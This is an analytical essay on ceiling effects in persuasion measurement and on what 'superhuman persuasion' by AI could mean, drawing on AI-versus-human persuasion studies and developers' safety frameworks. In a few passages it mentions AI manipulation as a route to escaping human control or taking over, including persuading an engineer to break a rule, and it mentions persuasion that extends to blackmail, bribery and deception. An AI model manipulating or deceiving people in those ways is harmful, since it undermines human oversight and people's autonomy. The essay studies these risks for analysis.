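A bounded opinion scale can limit how much attitude change a persuasion test measures. A persuadee who starts at 80 on a 0–100 scale can rise by at most 20 points, however skilled the persuader is. This remaining distance is the persuadee's *headroom*. Headroom differs between audiences and between issues, so persuaders' results may also differ for reasons unrelated to skill.

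For a persuader who argues in favour of a position,

> average headroom = 100 − average starting answer

On a 0-to-100 agreement scale, the average headroom for a persuader arguing against a statement is the average starting answer. Experiments need a small adjustment because the control group's answers also drift. If they rise from 40 to 43, the largest measurable effect of arguing for the statement is 57 points, not 60.

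Take two imaginary audiences. In the sceptical one, half the people start at 40 and half at 60, so the average headroom is 50. In the friendly one, half start at 70 and half at 90, so it is 20. Three persuaders would move anybody by 10, 25 or 40 points if the scale went on for ever, but nobody can answer above 100. The table shows the average change each would produce:

| Persuader | Sceptical audience | Friendly audience |
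|---|---|---|
| Weak (10 points) | 10 | 10 |
| Good (25 points) | 25 | 17.5 |
| Excellent (40 points) | 40 | 20 |

The excellent persuader leads the good one by 15 points with the sceptical audience but by only 2.5 with the friendly one. Each of the three persuaders is assumed to be equally skilled with both audiences, so the generalizability coefficient should be 1. The standard formulas instead give 0.60 for a single audience, as if two fifths of the variance between persuaders came from some of them suiting one audience better than the other. A fourth persuader who could move people by 60 points would score 20 with the friendly audience, the same as the excellent one. In a real experiment, which of those two came first with that audience would depend on chance, and a reader might mistake the changing order for specialisation.

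### Dividing by the room that was left

The easiest correction expresses the effect as a share of headroom:

> normalised change = persuasive effect / average headroom

A 10-point effect with 50 points of headroom and a 4-point effect with 20 points of headroom both come to 20%. The measure assumes that a persuader covers the same fraction of the remaining distance with every audience. If people instead move a fixed number of points until they reach the end of the scale, the measure overcorrects. The weak persuader in the table covers 20% of the sceptical audience's headroom and 50% of the friendly audience's, and so would appear to be especially good at persuading people who already agree.

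Normalised change can also give extreme scores for individuals who start near the top of the scale. Someone who goes from 98 to 100 scores 100%, while someone who drops from 98 to 90 scores −400%. Dividing the group's average change by its average headroom mostly avoids this problem. Google DeepMind's study of Gemini avoided it by counting only whether people had moved at least half of the remaining distance, but someone who began at 98 then needed to move only one point.

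For yes-or-no outcomes such as voting, economists often use the *persuasion rate*, which DellaVigna and Kaplan introduced in a 2007 study of Fox News. DellaVigna and Gentzkow give the formula in their 2009 review, *Persuasion: Empirical Evidence*:

> persuasion rate = (y_T − y_C) / (e_T − e_C) × 1 / (1 − y_0)

Here y_T and y_C are the shares of the treatment and control groups that take the action, e_T and e_C are the shares that receive the message, and y_0 is the share that would act without any message. Researchers who don't know y_0 use y_C instead. In the review's example, a mailing raises turnout by only 1 percentage point. But if 10% of the treatment group received it and 80% would have voted anyway, the persuasion rate is 0.01 / (0.1 × 0.2), or 50%.

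When everyone in the treatment group and nobody in the control group receives the message, the persuasion rate is the effect divided by the share not already persuaded. In a 1926 study, a card reminding people to register as voters raised registration from 33% to 42%. The effect was 9 points and 67% were not already persuaded, so the persuasion rate was 9/67, or 13.4%.

The choice of measure can change which audience looks more responsive. In one experiment that DellaVigna and Gentzkow describe, a women's clothing retailer sent some customers 17 catalogues instead of 12 over eight months. Purchases rose by 5% among frequent buyers and by 14% among infrequent ones, yet the persuasion rate was higher for the frequent buyers, at 7.0% compared with 4.3%. The measures disagree partly because the persuasion rate divides by the share of customers left to persuade, and partly because it counts whether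 customers bought anything and ignores how often they bought.

The persuasion rate has its own limits. Jun and Lee (2019), in *Identifying the Effect of Persuasion*, show that calculating it from group averages requires assuming that the message turns nobody against its position. If a message wins over ten people in a hundred and loses four, the averages show a gain of only six. Such losses can happen in practice, as when Bonomi's argument for a trade agreement lowered support when readers disliked the source's view of abortion. If some people in the treatment group never receive the message, the usual formula may not give the persuasion rate for any actual group of people, and the version that uses y_C can exceed 100%.

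Using the rate on a 0–100 scale also requires a cut-off for agreement. With a cut-off of 50, a move from 49 to 51 counts as a conversion, but a move from 10 to 45 does not.

### A scale without ends

Statisticians can also treat each answer as a reading of some underlying leaning that has no maximum. They call this a *latent scale*. A common choice for percentages is the log-odds:

> log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

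Suppose a persuader adds 0.5 to the log-odds of agreement in every audience. In an audience where 50% already agree, the log-odds rise from 0 to 0.5 and agreement rises to 62%, a gain of 12 points. Where 90% already agree, the log-odds rise from about 2.2 to 2.7 and agreement rises to 94%, a gain of 4 points.

Log-odds compress the bottom of the scale as well as the top, which normalised change does not. The table compares the two corrections for a persuader who raises agreement from 50% to 62%:

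| Starting agreement | After the same push in log-odds | After covering the same share of headroom |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15% | 32% |
| 50% | 62% | 62% |
| 90% | 94% | 92% |

The corrections give nearly the same results for friendly audiences but very different results for hostile ones. Under normalised change, people at the bottom of the scale have the most room to move up, whereas on the latent scale they are about as hard to shift as people at the top. To find out which is closer to the truth, researchers would have to measure the same persuaders' effects on people with many different starting attitudes, and they would need some reason to believe that the persuaders had pushed equally hard each time.

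Correcting the scale doesn't help a campaign that only wants votes. If 90% of an audience already agree, the campaign will gain about four more supporters per hundred people, so it should probably spend its money elsewhere, no matter how high its persuader's corrected score is.

### Which interactions survive a change of scale

Whether two factors interact can depend on the scale used to measure the outcome. Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011), in *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, illustrate this with a 100-kilometre drive. Speeding up from 40 to 50 km/h saves 30 minutes, while speeding up from 60 to 70 km/h saves only about 14, even though both are increases of 10 km/h. The starting speed and the increase therefore interact strongly when the outcome is journey time, but not when it is speed.

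The scores psychologists measure usually don't change in proportion to the quantities they draw conclusions about. In *On interpretation of interactions*, Loftus (1978) asked what psychologists could safely conclude if they knew only that a higher score meant more of the underlying quantity. His example was a memory test in which recall fell faster in one condition than in another. Depending on the curve that linked recall to the information still in memory, the difference in forgetting could persist, vanish or reverse. Knowing that the curve was S-shaped would not help, because such a curve bends one way at the bottom and the other way at the top.

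An interaction is called *removable* if some order-preserving transformation can eliminate it. The only interactions that no such transformation can eliminate are crossovers, in which two conditions change order, as in a rank reversal.

Crossovers are rare in at least one area of psychology. Wagenmakers and colleagues examined 66 significant interactions in the 2008 volume of *Psychology and Aging* and classified only four as nonremovable. Many of the others were borderline cases, in which a difference appeared in one condition but seemed absent in the other. They warn against relying on such cases when people score close to the maximum, because small differences are then very hard to detect. Two persuaders may differ greatly in ability but tie with an audience that already agrees, because its ratings have little room to rise.

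Loftus's guarantee covers the averages that researchers compare, but a ceiling limits individual answers before they are averaged, so it can create a rank reversal by itself. For example, one persuader might move half of any audience by 40 points and the rest not at all, while another moves everyone by 15. If everyone starts at 50 on a 100-point scale, the first persuader has the larger average effect, 20 points to 15. If everyone starts at 80, the people who would have moved by 40 can move by only 20, so the first persuader's average effect falls to 10 while the second's stays at 15. A reversal is much more convincing when few people have reached the end of the scale.

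An interaction that can be removed by rescaling may still be real. Birnbaum (1974) asked people to rate how likable someone described by two adjectives would be, and found that the effect of one adjective depended on the other. Rescaling could have removed this interaction, so he also collected separate judgements of differences in likableness. These supported the original rating scale, and he concluded that the interaction was real. Persuasion researchers could test their scales in a similar way, for example by checking whether a move from 80 to 90 predicts as much extra willingness to donate as a move from 40 to 50.

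### AI's lead among people who disagree

In the UK expert study, AI led human persuaders by 8.7 percentage points among people at the 25th percentile of initial agreement and by 3.7 among those at the 75th. This does not by itself show that AI is especially good with sceptics, because a ceiling could also narrow the lead near the top of the scale. AI was ahead at both points, so the interaction is removable, meaning that rescaling the attitude measure could eliminate it.

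Hackenburg and colleagues don't give the scores at those percentiles in the main article, and the conclusion depends heavily on them. The table expresses AI's lead as a share of headroom for three invented pairs:

| Scores at the 25th and 75th percentiles | Lead at the 25th | Lead at the 75th |
|---|---|---|
| 40 and 60 | 14.5% | 9.3% |
| 30 and 70 | 12.4% | 12.3% |
| 20 and 80 | 10.9% | 18.5% |

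If sceptics score 30 and people who already agree score 70, AI has the same proportional lead in both groups and no special strength with sceptics. If the scores were further apart, AI would look stronger among people who already agree.

The conclusion changes on the latent scale. Suppose the scores of 30 and 70 are percentages, and that humans push everyone by 0.3 log-odds and AI by 0.6. Humans would then raise a score of 30 by about 7 points and AI by about 14, which is close to their average effects. AI's lead would be 7.2 points at 30 and 5.1 at 70, a drop of about 2 points even with equal skill in both groups. The lead actually shrank by 5 points, so AI might have some real advantage with sceptics after all.

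Among people who initially opposed a stance, 48% of those who talked to AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24–34% of those who talked to humans, depending on the group of humans. Opponents have plenty of room to move up the scale, so this is good evidence that AI is more persuasive than humans with that audience. But there is no matching figure for supporters, who can't be converted to a stance they already hold, so this result doesn't settle the question either.

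The same problem affects comparisons between issues. AI's lead ranged from 3.0 to 9.6 points across the ten policy stances, and some of that spread may come from differences in how many people already agreed with each stance. Plotting each issue's lead against its average headroom would be a simple way to check this.

### Ceilings of the scale, the persuader and the audience

When a persuader's results stop rising, an average can't show why. People may have reached the end of the scale, even though their opinions could go further. The persuader may have run out of time or good arguments, when someone else could have done more. Or people may be unwilling to move any further for anyone.

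The first thing to check is whether final answers pile up at the end of the scale, since only that pattern suggests a ceiling. Suppose everyone starts at 40 on a 0–100 scale and the average rises to 50. If every person has moved to 50, the scale has constrained nobody. If one person in six has moved to 100 and the others have stayed at 40, the average is the same, but the scale may be hiding further change in the people who moved. In a related check, the petition researchers asked whether their seven-point scale explained why existing supporters showed little change.

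People who all answer 100 on an attitude scale may still differ in what they would do about the issue. Researchers can offer them increasingly demanding actions, such as giving £1, then £20, then an evening a week. If two persuaders tie on the scale but one gets more people to take the demanding actions, the scale has probably hidden a difference between them. The donation experiment had a ceiling too, because participants could give no more than their £1 bonus, even if AI had persuaded them to give £5. Demanding actions are an imperfect substitute for a longer scale, however, because the methods that prompt action partly differ from those that change opinions.

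Counter-persuasion could also reveal differences hidden at the top of the scale. Two people might both answer 100 when, on a longer scale, one would answer 105 and the other 140. An opponent who moves each of them back by 30 points will bring the first down to 75, while the second still answers 100. A later survey can also reveal such differences if opinions drift back over time. In the earlier UK experiments, 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after a month, according to Hackenburg and colleagues. Two persuaders who tie at the top of the scale at first might therefore differ a month later. But that gap would not prove that their initial effects differed, because one of them may have used more memorable arguments.

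Researchers can test whether the persuader or the audience is limiting attitude change by trying different persuaders on similar audiences. The elite debaters moved people by 8.3 points and the AI systems moved similar people by 13.9, so 8.3 was not the audience's limit. When AI had to write as slowly and briefly as the debaters, it lost its lead over the coached debaters. The scale and the audience had not changed, so typing speed seems to have limited how far the persuaders could move people.

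Resistance is a more likely explanation when people have room to move on the scale but very few do. Jun and Lee (2026), in *Bounding the Effect of Persuasion with Monotonicity Assumptions*, reanalysed data on 56 televised election debates in seven countries. The outcome was whether people's stated voting intention matched their eventual vote. Watching a debate raised the share of matches by at most 0.7 percentage points. The persuasion rate, which is the share of people who moved among those who could have, was at most about 3%, so lack of headroom can't explain the small effect. Jun and Lee call those who stayed put "never-persuadable", but the label refers only to watching a debate, and a friend or a long conversation might have persuaded some of them.

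### When the average stops well short of the end

AI's average effect of 13.9 points on UK policy opinions is far below the likely headroom. If the average headroom was about 50 points, the effect was 28% of it. This average reflects only what the AI systems in the first two studies achieved, in conversations with a median length of 14 minutes, so it doesn't show how far people can be persuaded or how firmly they resist.

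In the experiments with 19 AI systems, the best combinations of system, training and instructions moved people well beyond the average, so earlier averages weren't limits. The line that Hackenburg and colleagues fitted to their results predicts that a hundredfold increase in computing would add about 3.2 points, which is slow progress but not a plateau.

The unused headroom doesn't show how much more persuasion is possible either. If no one could persuade half of an audience and the other half had 50 points of headroom each, the highest possible average effect would be 25 points, and an effect of 13.9 points would already be more than half of that. To find the limit, researchers would have to test a series of better persuaders and longer conversations on the same kind of audience. If the effects levelled off while most people were still answering well below 100, the most likely reason would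 be resistance to persuasion, unless the persuaders all shared the same weakness.

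## Is superhuman persuasion a coherent target?

People who warn about AI persuasion often say that a system may one day be superhuman at it. In chess, "superhuman" has a clear meaning because there is one ranking of players, and a program can beat the person at the top. But persuaders may rank differently from one issue or audience to the next, so it isn't clear what an AI system would have to do to count as superhuman.

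### Where the phrase comes from

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom described a similar idea, which he called "social manipulation". According to *Superintelligence 8*, an online reading group's summary of one chapter, it was one of six "superpowers" that might help an AI system take control of the world. Bostrom counted it as a single power, although its uses ranged from escaping human control to winning support. Talking one engineer into breaking a rule may take very different skills from winning over the public. The superpowers were also relative to other agents nearby, so a system could have this one without being able to persuade everybody.

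Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote on 25 October 2023 that he expected AI to be "capable of superhuman persuasion well before it is superhuman at general intelligence" (the University of Birmingham's *Super-persuasive AI* reproduces the post). This assumes that persuasion can develop well ahead of other abilities, but the post gave no test for deciding when the forecast had come true. The Decoder's *OpenAI's Sam Altman warned of AI's "superhuman persuasion" in 2023* (2025) said that 2025 had proved him right, but its warning was about "understanding" as a business model, which is different from winning arguments.

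In October 2025, Sam Altman said in Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* that accidental AI persuasion worried him more than an intentional takeover. An AI that persuades people by accident isn't arguing for a chosen position, so an experiment that measures how far people move toward a chosen position could miss its influence entirely.

Since the UK expert study appeared in June 2026, people have also used such words for existing results. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, put "Superpersuasion" in the headline of his newsletter report on the study (Clark, in *Import AI 462*). He called the results definitive, though only for text-based persuasion. About seven months earlier, *A superpersuasive autonomous policy debating system* (2025) had used a similar word for software that takes part in competitive policy debates.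 Its preliminary results were about the strategic quality of the debating, not changes of opinion.

### What the developers' thresholds measure

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* tracked persuasion as one of four risks, each rated on a single scale from low to critical. The second version, *Preparedness Framework* (2025), has no threshold for persuasion. Instead, OpenAI relies on rules for its models' behaviour, limits on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse. A limit on campaigning doesn't depend on measuring ability, so it can work even if a model's persuasiveness varies from case to case, but it covers only the uses OpenAI thought to restrict.

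Some critics objected to the removal. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now treat persuasion as a broader social and regulatory issue. OpenAI's approach may change again. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was rewriting the framework in August 2026, though because of a concern about cybersecurity rather than persuasion.

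Google DeepMind (2025), by contrast, added a threshold for harmful manipulation. The current version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) says a model reaches this threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts", with severe additional harm as a likely result. Google calls the threshold exploratory and says research on it is at an early stage. The framework has only one threshold for manipulation, while for chemical and biological weapons it also has a lower level that calls for milder precautions.

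This threshold compares harm with what would happen in a world without generative AI, not the model with human persuaders. A model could therefore cross it while being less persuasive than a good canvasser, if it reached enough people. A model that outperformed every human debater, but only on a low-stakes issue such as parking charges, could stay below it.

A single threshold for several contexts is also a problem, because Google DeepMind's own study of Gemini found that results in policy, finance and health predicted each other poorly. It is unclear from the definition whether a model has to succeed in one high-stakes context or in several. If one is enough, each context in effect has its own threshold, and passing a safety test in health would be weak evidence of safety in finance.

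### Three readings

"Superhuman persuasion" can mean at least three things, and each needs different evidence.

The most modest definition of superhuman persuasion is that an AI system persuades better than expert humans on a stated task. Testing this requires a randomised contest like those in the UK expert study, where AI outperformed the participating experts in typed conversations about ten policies and in raising small donations for one charity. But under this definition, almost anything can count as superhuman if the task is narrow enough or the experts are weak.

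A stronger claim is that an AI system beats the best human for each combination of issue, audience, medium and goal. Ten issues, five audiences, three media and four goals would make 600 combinations. If people's answers vary as much as they did in the UK study, an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point difference between two persuaders requires about 570 conversations with each. For every combination, researchers would first have to find the best human, who would then need about 133 hours to hold those conversations at 14 minutes each.

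They could test a random sample of combinations instead. If a system won in all 60 combinations sampled, they could be 95% confident that it would lose in no more than about 5% of the rest. This assumes that each win was clear enough to rule out chance.

The evidence so far covers a small part of that grid. AI led on all ten issues, and no individual human persuader had an estimated effect above the AI average, but nearly all of this evidence comes from typed conversations about policy with people in one country. The researchers also did not recruit persuaders to match particular audiences, such as a respected farmer to talk to other farmers.

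The person best able to persuade someone may be somebody they know. One forum writer points out that his mother can get him to send her flowers on Mother's Day and an AI system can't. If the comparison includes friends and family, AI will lose in many cases for reasons that have little to do with skill at argument. Anyone who claims that AI beats the best human in every case should say whether friends and family count.

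In its most ambitious sense, superhuman persuasion means that an AI system can persuade almost anyone of almost anything. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) comes close to this when it compares superhuman persuasion with an intelligent adult's ability to get a child to act against the child's own interests. This standard concerns how often persuasion succeeds, so a system could outperform every human without meeting it. For example, if the best human persuades 2% of an audience in every case and an AI system persuades 4%, the system still fails with 96% of the audience.

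To test the extreme claim, researchers would have to ask hostile audiences to make large sacrifices and count how many agreed. They would also have to define "almost" numerically, perhaps as 95% of people for 95% of requests. Results so far are nowhere near that. In the UK study, about half of the people who opposed a policy still didn't support it after talking to AI, even though debaters had chosen the policies because they seemed easy to argue for. Sceptics sometimes show that the extreme claim is implausible and conclude that AI can't be much more persuasive than people, but the modest claim can be true even if the extreme one is false.

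People also disagree about which methods count as persuasion. One forum commenter rejected the idea of superhuman persuasion until a friend explained that others meant it to include blackmail, bribery, deception and drugs. *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), on AI systems influencing one another, separates persuasion from deception and coercion by how each affects the target's decision. Deceiving someone takes different abilities from persuading them honestly, such as spotting what they can't check and keeping a false story consistent. A bribe works mostly because of the money. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* gives the example of an AI system that wins over a dictator by offering technological or political advantages, which is closer to a trade than to an argument.

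### Does "superhuman" need a single scale?

Someone could object that "superhuman persuasion" makes no sense without a single scale of persuasiveness. Superhuman means better than the best human, and there is a best human only if people can be ranked. If one person is more persuasive about housing and another about vaccines, neither is the better persuader overall, so there is no best human for an AI system to beat.

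But a system can beat every human in every case without anyone having to rank the humans. The table shows invented persuasive effects, in percentage points, for three people and two AI systems:

| Persuader | Housing, with renters | Vaccines, with parents | Donations, from pensioners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maya | 12 | 3 | 5 |
| Tom | 4 | 10 | 6 |
| Ruth | 6 | 5 | 11 |
| Best human in each case | 12 | 10 | 11 |
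| AI system X | 14 | 12 | 13 |
| AI system Y | 20 | 16 | 7 |

Each of the three people ranks first among the humans in one column, so they have no stable order, but System X beats all of them in every column. Economists and game theorists call this *dominance*. It doesn't require a common unit, because each comparison stays within one column, so we could measure donations in pence and opinions in log-odds.

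Nor does X have to win by the same means each time.

The definition needs a small change to allow for ties. If no one can persuade a certain audience, or if every good persuader moves it to the end of the scale, X can at best equal the humans. A more sensible definition would require that X never does worse than the humans and sometimes does better.

This reply fails for System Y, which is far ahead on housing and vaccines but behind Ruth on donations. If the three cases count equally, Y averages 14.3 points and Ruth 7.3. But Ruth has the higher average if donations get more than about 76% of the weight and the other two cases split the rest equally. A charity would do better to hire Ruth and a housing campaign would do better to use Y, so they could correctly give different answers about which is more persuasive.

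Decathlon organisers solve the same problem with an agreed table of points for each event, but persuasion has no such table. Totals also depend on the choice of units, since measuring donations on a different scale changes how much they contribute.

Researchers have compared AI systems with expert humans in too few cases to tell whether today's systems are more like X or like Y. If they are like Y, the question of whether they are superhuman will have no definite answer until someone states the weights.

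### A ladder with mixed rungs

Writers on internet forums about AI risk have tried to make the idea more precise. One proposes a scale that starts below human ability, then goes from an ordinary person or good car salesman to a charismatic leader who can get people to devote their lives to a cause. The next level, "hypnotic", is beyond any human, and the top level is complete control of someone's behaviour. The hypnotic level has two versions: persuading a great many people at once with a personal approach to each, and getting individuals to act out of character by means that nobody understands. The writer would be surprised if anything beyond the mass version were possible.

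The ladder makes people specify how much they are claiming, but it assumes that persuasiveness is a single general ability, and its rungs measure different things. The salesman and the leader differ in how much they can get people to do, while the mass version of the hypnotic level is mainly about how many people a system reaches. An AI system might be on two rungs at once if it could argue about energy policy better than a champion debater but couldn't talk anyone into a romantic weekend.

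The writer also doubts that charismatic leaders owe their success mainly to skill, because most of them found an audience that was ready for them. If so, "as persuasive as a charismatic leader" doesn't describe a fixed level of ability that an AI system could reach and then use in any situation.

### Combining the best of every human

Another forum argument starts with the salespeople, politicians and cult leaders who are extraordinarily persuasive with certain people. Each fails with most people, but most people may be susceptible to somebody. An AI system that could do what each of them does with the right person would therefore be more persuasive than any one of them.

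This argument doesn't assume general ability, and it works best if human persuaders are specialists. If one person were the best in every case, a combination of all humans would be no better than that person. In the table, the best human in each case averages 11 points, compared with 7.3 for Ruth, who has the highest average of the three.

Using the best debater on each issue could produce a large gain. Suppose debaters have a standard deviation of 0.7 points in general ability and, as an assumption, a further 1.4 points in skill on each issue. The best of 56 debaters on a given issue would then be about 3.6 points above average, while the debater with the highest general ability would be only about 1.6 points above. A composite of the best debater on each issue would move people by about 11.9 points, compared with 8.3 for the average debater. That is still less than the AI systems' 13.9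 points.

But such a composite would match, not beat, the best specialist in each case, so it would be superhuman only in the sense that no single human could do as well overall.

A superhuman persuader would also have to recognise which approach each person needed. So far, giving AI systems personal details about the people they are trying to persuade has made them little more persuasive. Some advantages also can't be copied, because they depend on who is speaking. Trump was better at persuading Republicans to think well of immigrants than an actor who read out the same words.

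### Intelligence and the cat

Other forum writers argue that success in almost every field correlates with general intelligence, even among top performers. If persuasion is no exception, a superintelligent system should be extremely good at it. This argument does depend on persuasiveness being a general ability that rises with intelligence, whatever the issue or audience.

Cognitive ability predicts how people fare in negotiations, which gives some support to the idea that greater intelligence makes people more persuasive. But the effect could be small. If the correlation between intelligence and persuasiveness were 0.3, and persuasiveness had a standard deviation of 2 points, someone three standard deviations above average in intelligence would be expected to move people only 1.8 points more than an average person would. Extrapolating to a system far more intelligent than any human gives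 larger numbers, but data on humans can't show whether the relationship stays linear that far. Critics on the forums think it flattens out because audiences, unlike a chessboard, are unpredictable and push back.

The software developer Maciej Cegłowski makes a similar point with a joke about Albert Einstein trying to get his unwilling cat into a carrier. Einstein's intelligence won't help him, so he will have to use force, and even then he may well fail.

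The example of Einstein and the cat is a good reply to the claim that enough intelligence can persuade anyone of anything, because intelligence has no effect on this audience. It does little to answer more modest claims, since most people, unlike cats, can follow an argument. Those claims also require only that Einstein do better than other people, even if he fails. A neighbour who knows that this cat will do anything for tuna would probably beat him, but only by knowing something about this one audience.

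The analogy of an adult persuading a child is no better. Children depend on adults, usually trust them and often get sweets for cooperating, so the adult's success isn't due only to intelligence. The answers suggested by the cat and child analogies look obvious because of the audience in each, and neither analogy shows what would happen with a well-informed adult who has reasons to say no.

### Is a slight advantage enough?

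Some forum writers think AI could change a whole society if it were even slightly more reliable than the best human persuaders and could talk to a large part of the population in a way that was hard to avoid. The people it persuaded would also influence each other.

This requires the advantage to hold with many audiences, but not all. For example, a candidate who trails by two points can draw level if 1% of voters switch from the leader. Hackenburg and colleagues warn more generally that a campaign with the most capable AI could beat rivals who have a stronger case or more talented advocates.

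Most of the work in this argument is done by things other than skill, though. It helps to separate four advantages:

- *Skill* is how far a persuader moves someone with the same number of words and the same amount of time.
- *Speed* is how much the persuader can say in that time.
- *Scale* is how many conversations the persuader can hold.
- *Access* is whom the persuader can reach, how often, and with what money or knowledge about them.

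Suppose a canvasser talks to 40 people a day and wins over 6% of them, or two to three people. An AI system that wins over 3% of people in 100,000 conversations gains 3,000. A campaign would prefer the AI system, even though the canvasser is twice as persuasive per conversation.

*Artificial Influence* (2023) listed many such advantages before the recent experiments. AI systems cost less per conversation, don't tire, and can check in with someone as often as is most effective. They have no reputation to protect. They can also write many replies and choose the most promising, much as a politician might pick from several speechwriters' drafts.

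Whether AI has met even the modest standard against the best humans depends on whether its speed counts, because it merely tied with coached debaters when it had to write as briefly and slowly as they did. Clark calls those limits artificial, which is fair if the question is what AI can do for a campaign. But the limits make the comparison informative for judging whether AI argues better than the best debaters.

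Who benefits also depends on access. A slight advantage can win an election if only one side has a capable system, but much of that advantage may cancel out if both sides have one. Hackenburg and colleagues, whom Clark quotes, say that cheap and widely available AI persuasion could help small charities and people without lawyers compete with richer opponents.

Scale may also weaken persuasion. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that propaganda already costs perhaps ten billion dollars a year and digital advertising hundreds of billions, so there is plenty of money for AI persuasion. It also warns that people may respond by stubbornly refusing to take even good new ideas seriously. Then we can't estimate the total effect by multiplying the result of one conversation by the number of people reached. A system that moves people by 14 points in an experiment might move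 them much less once they have had a hundred such conversations and started to ignore them.
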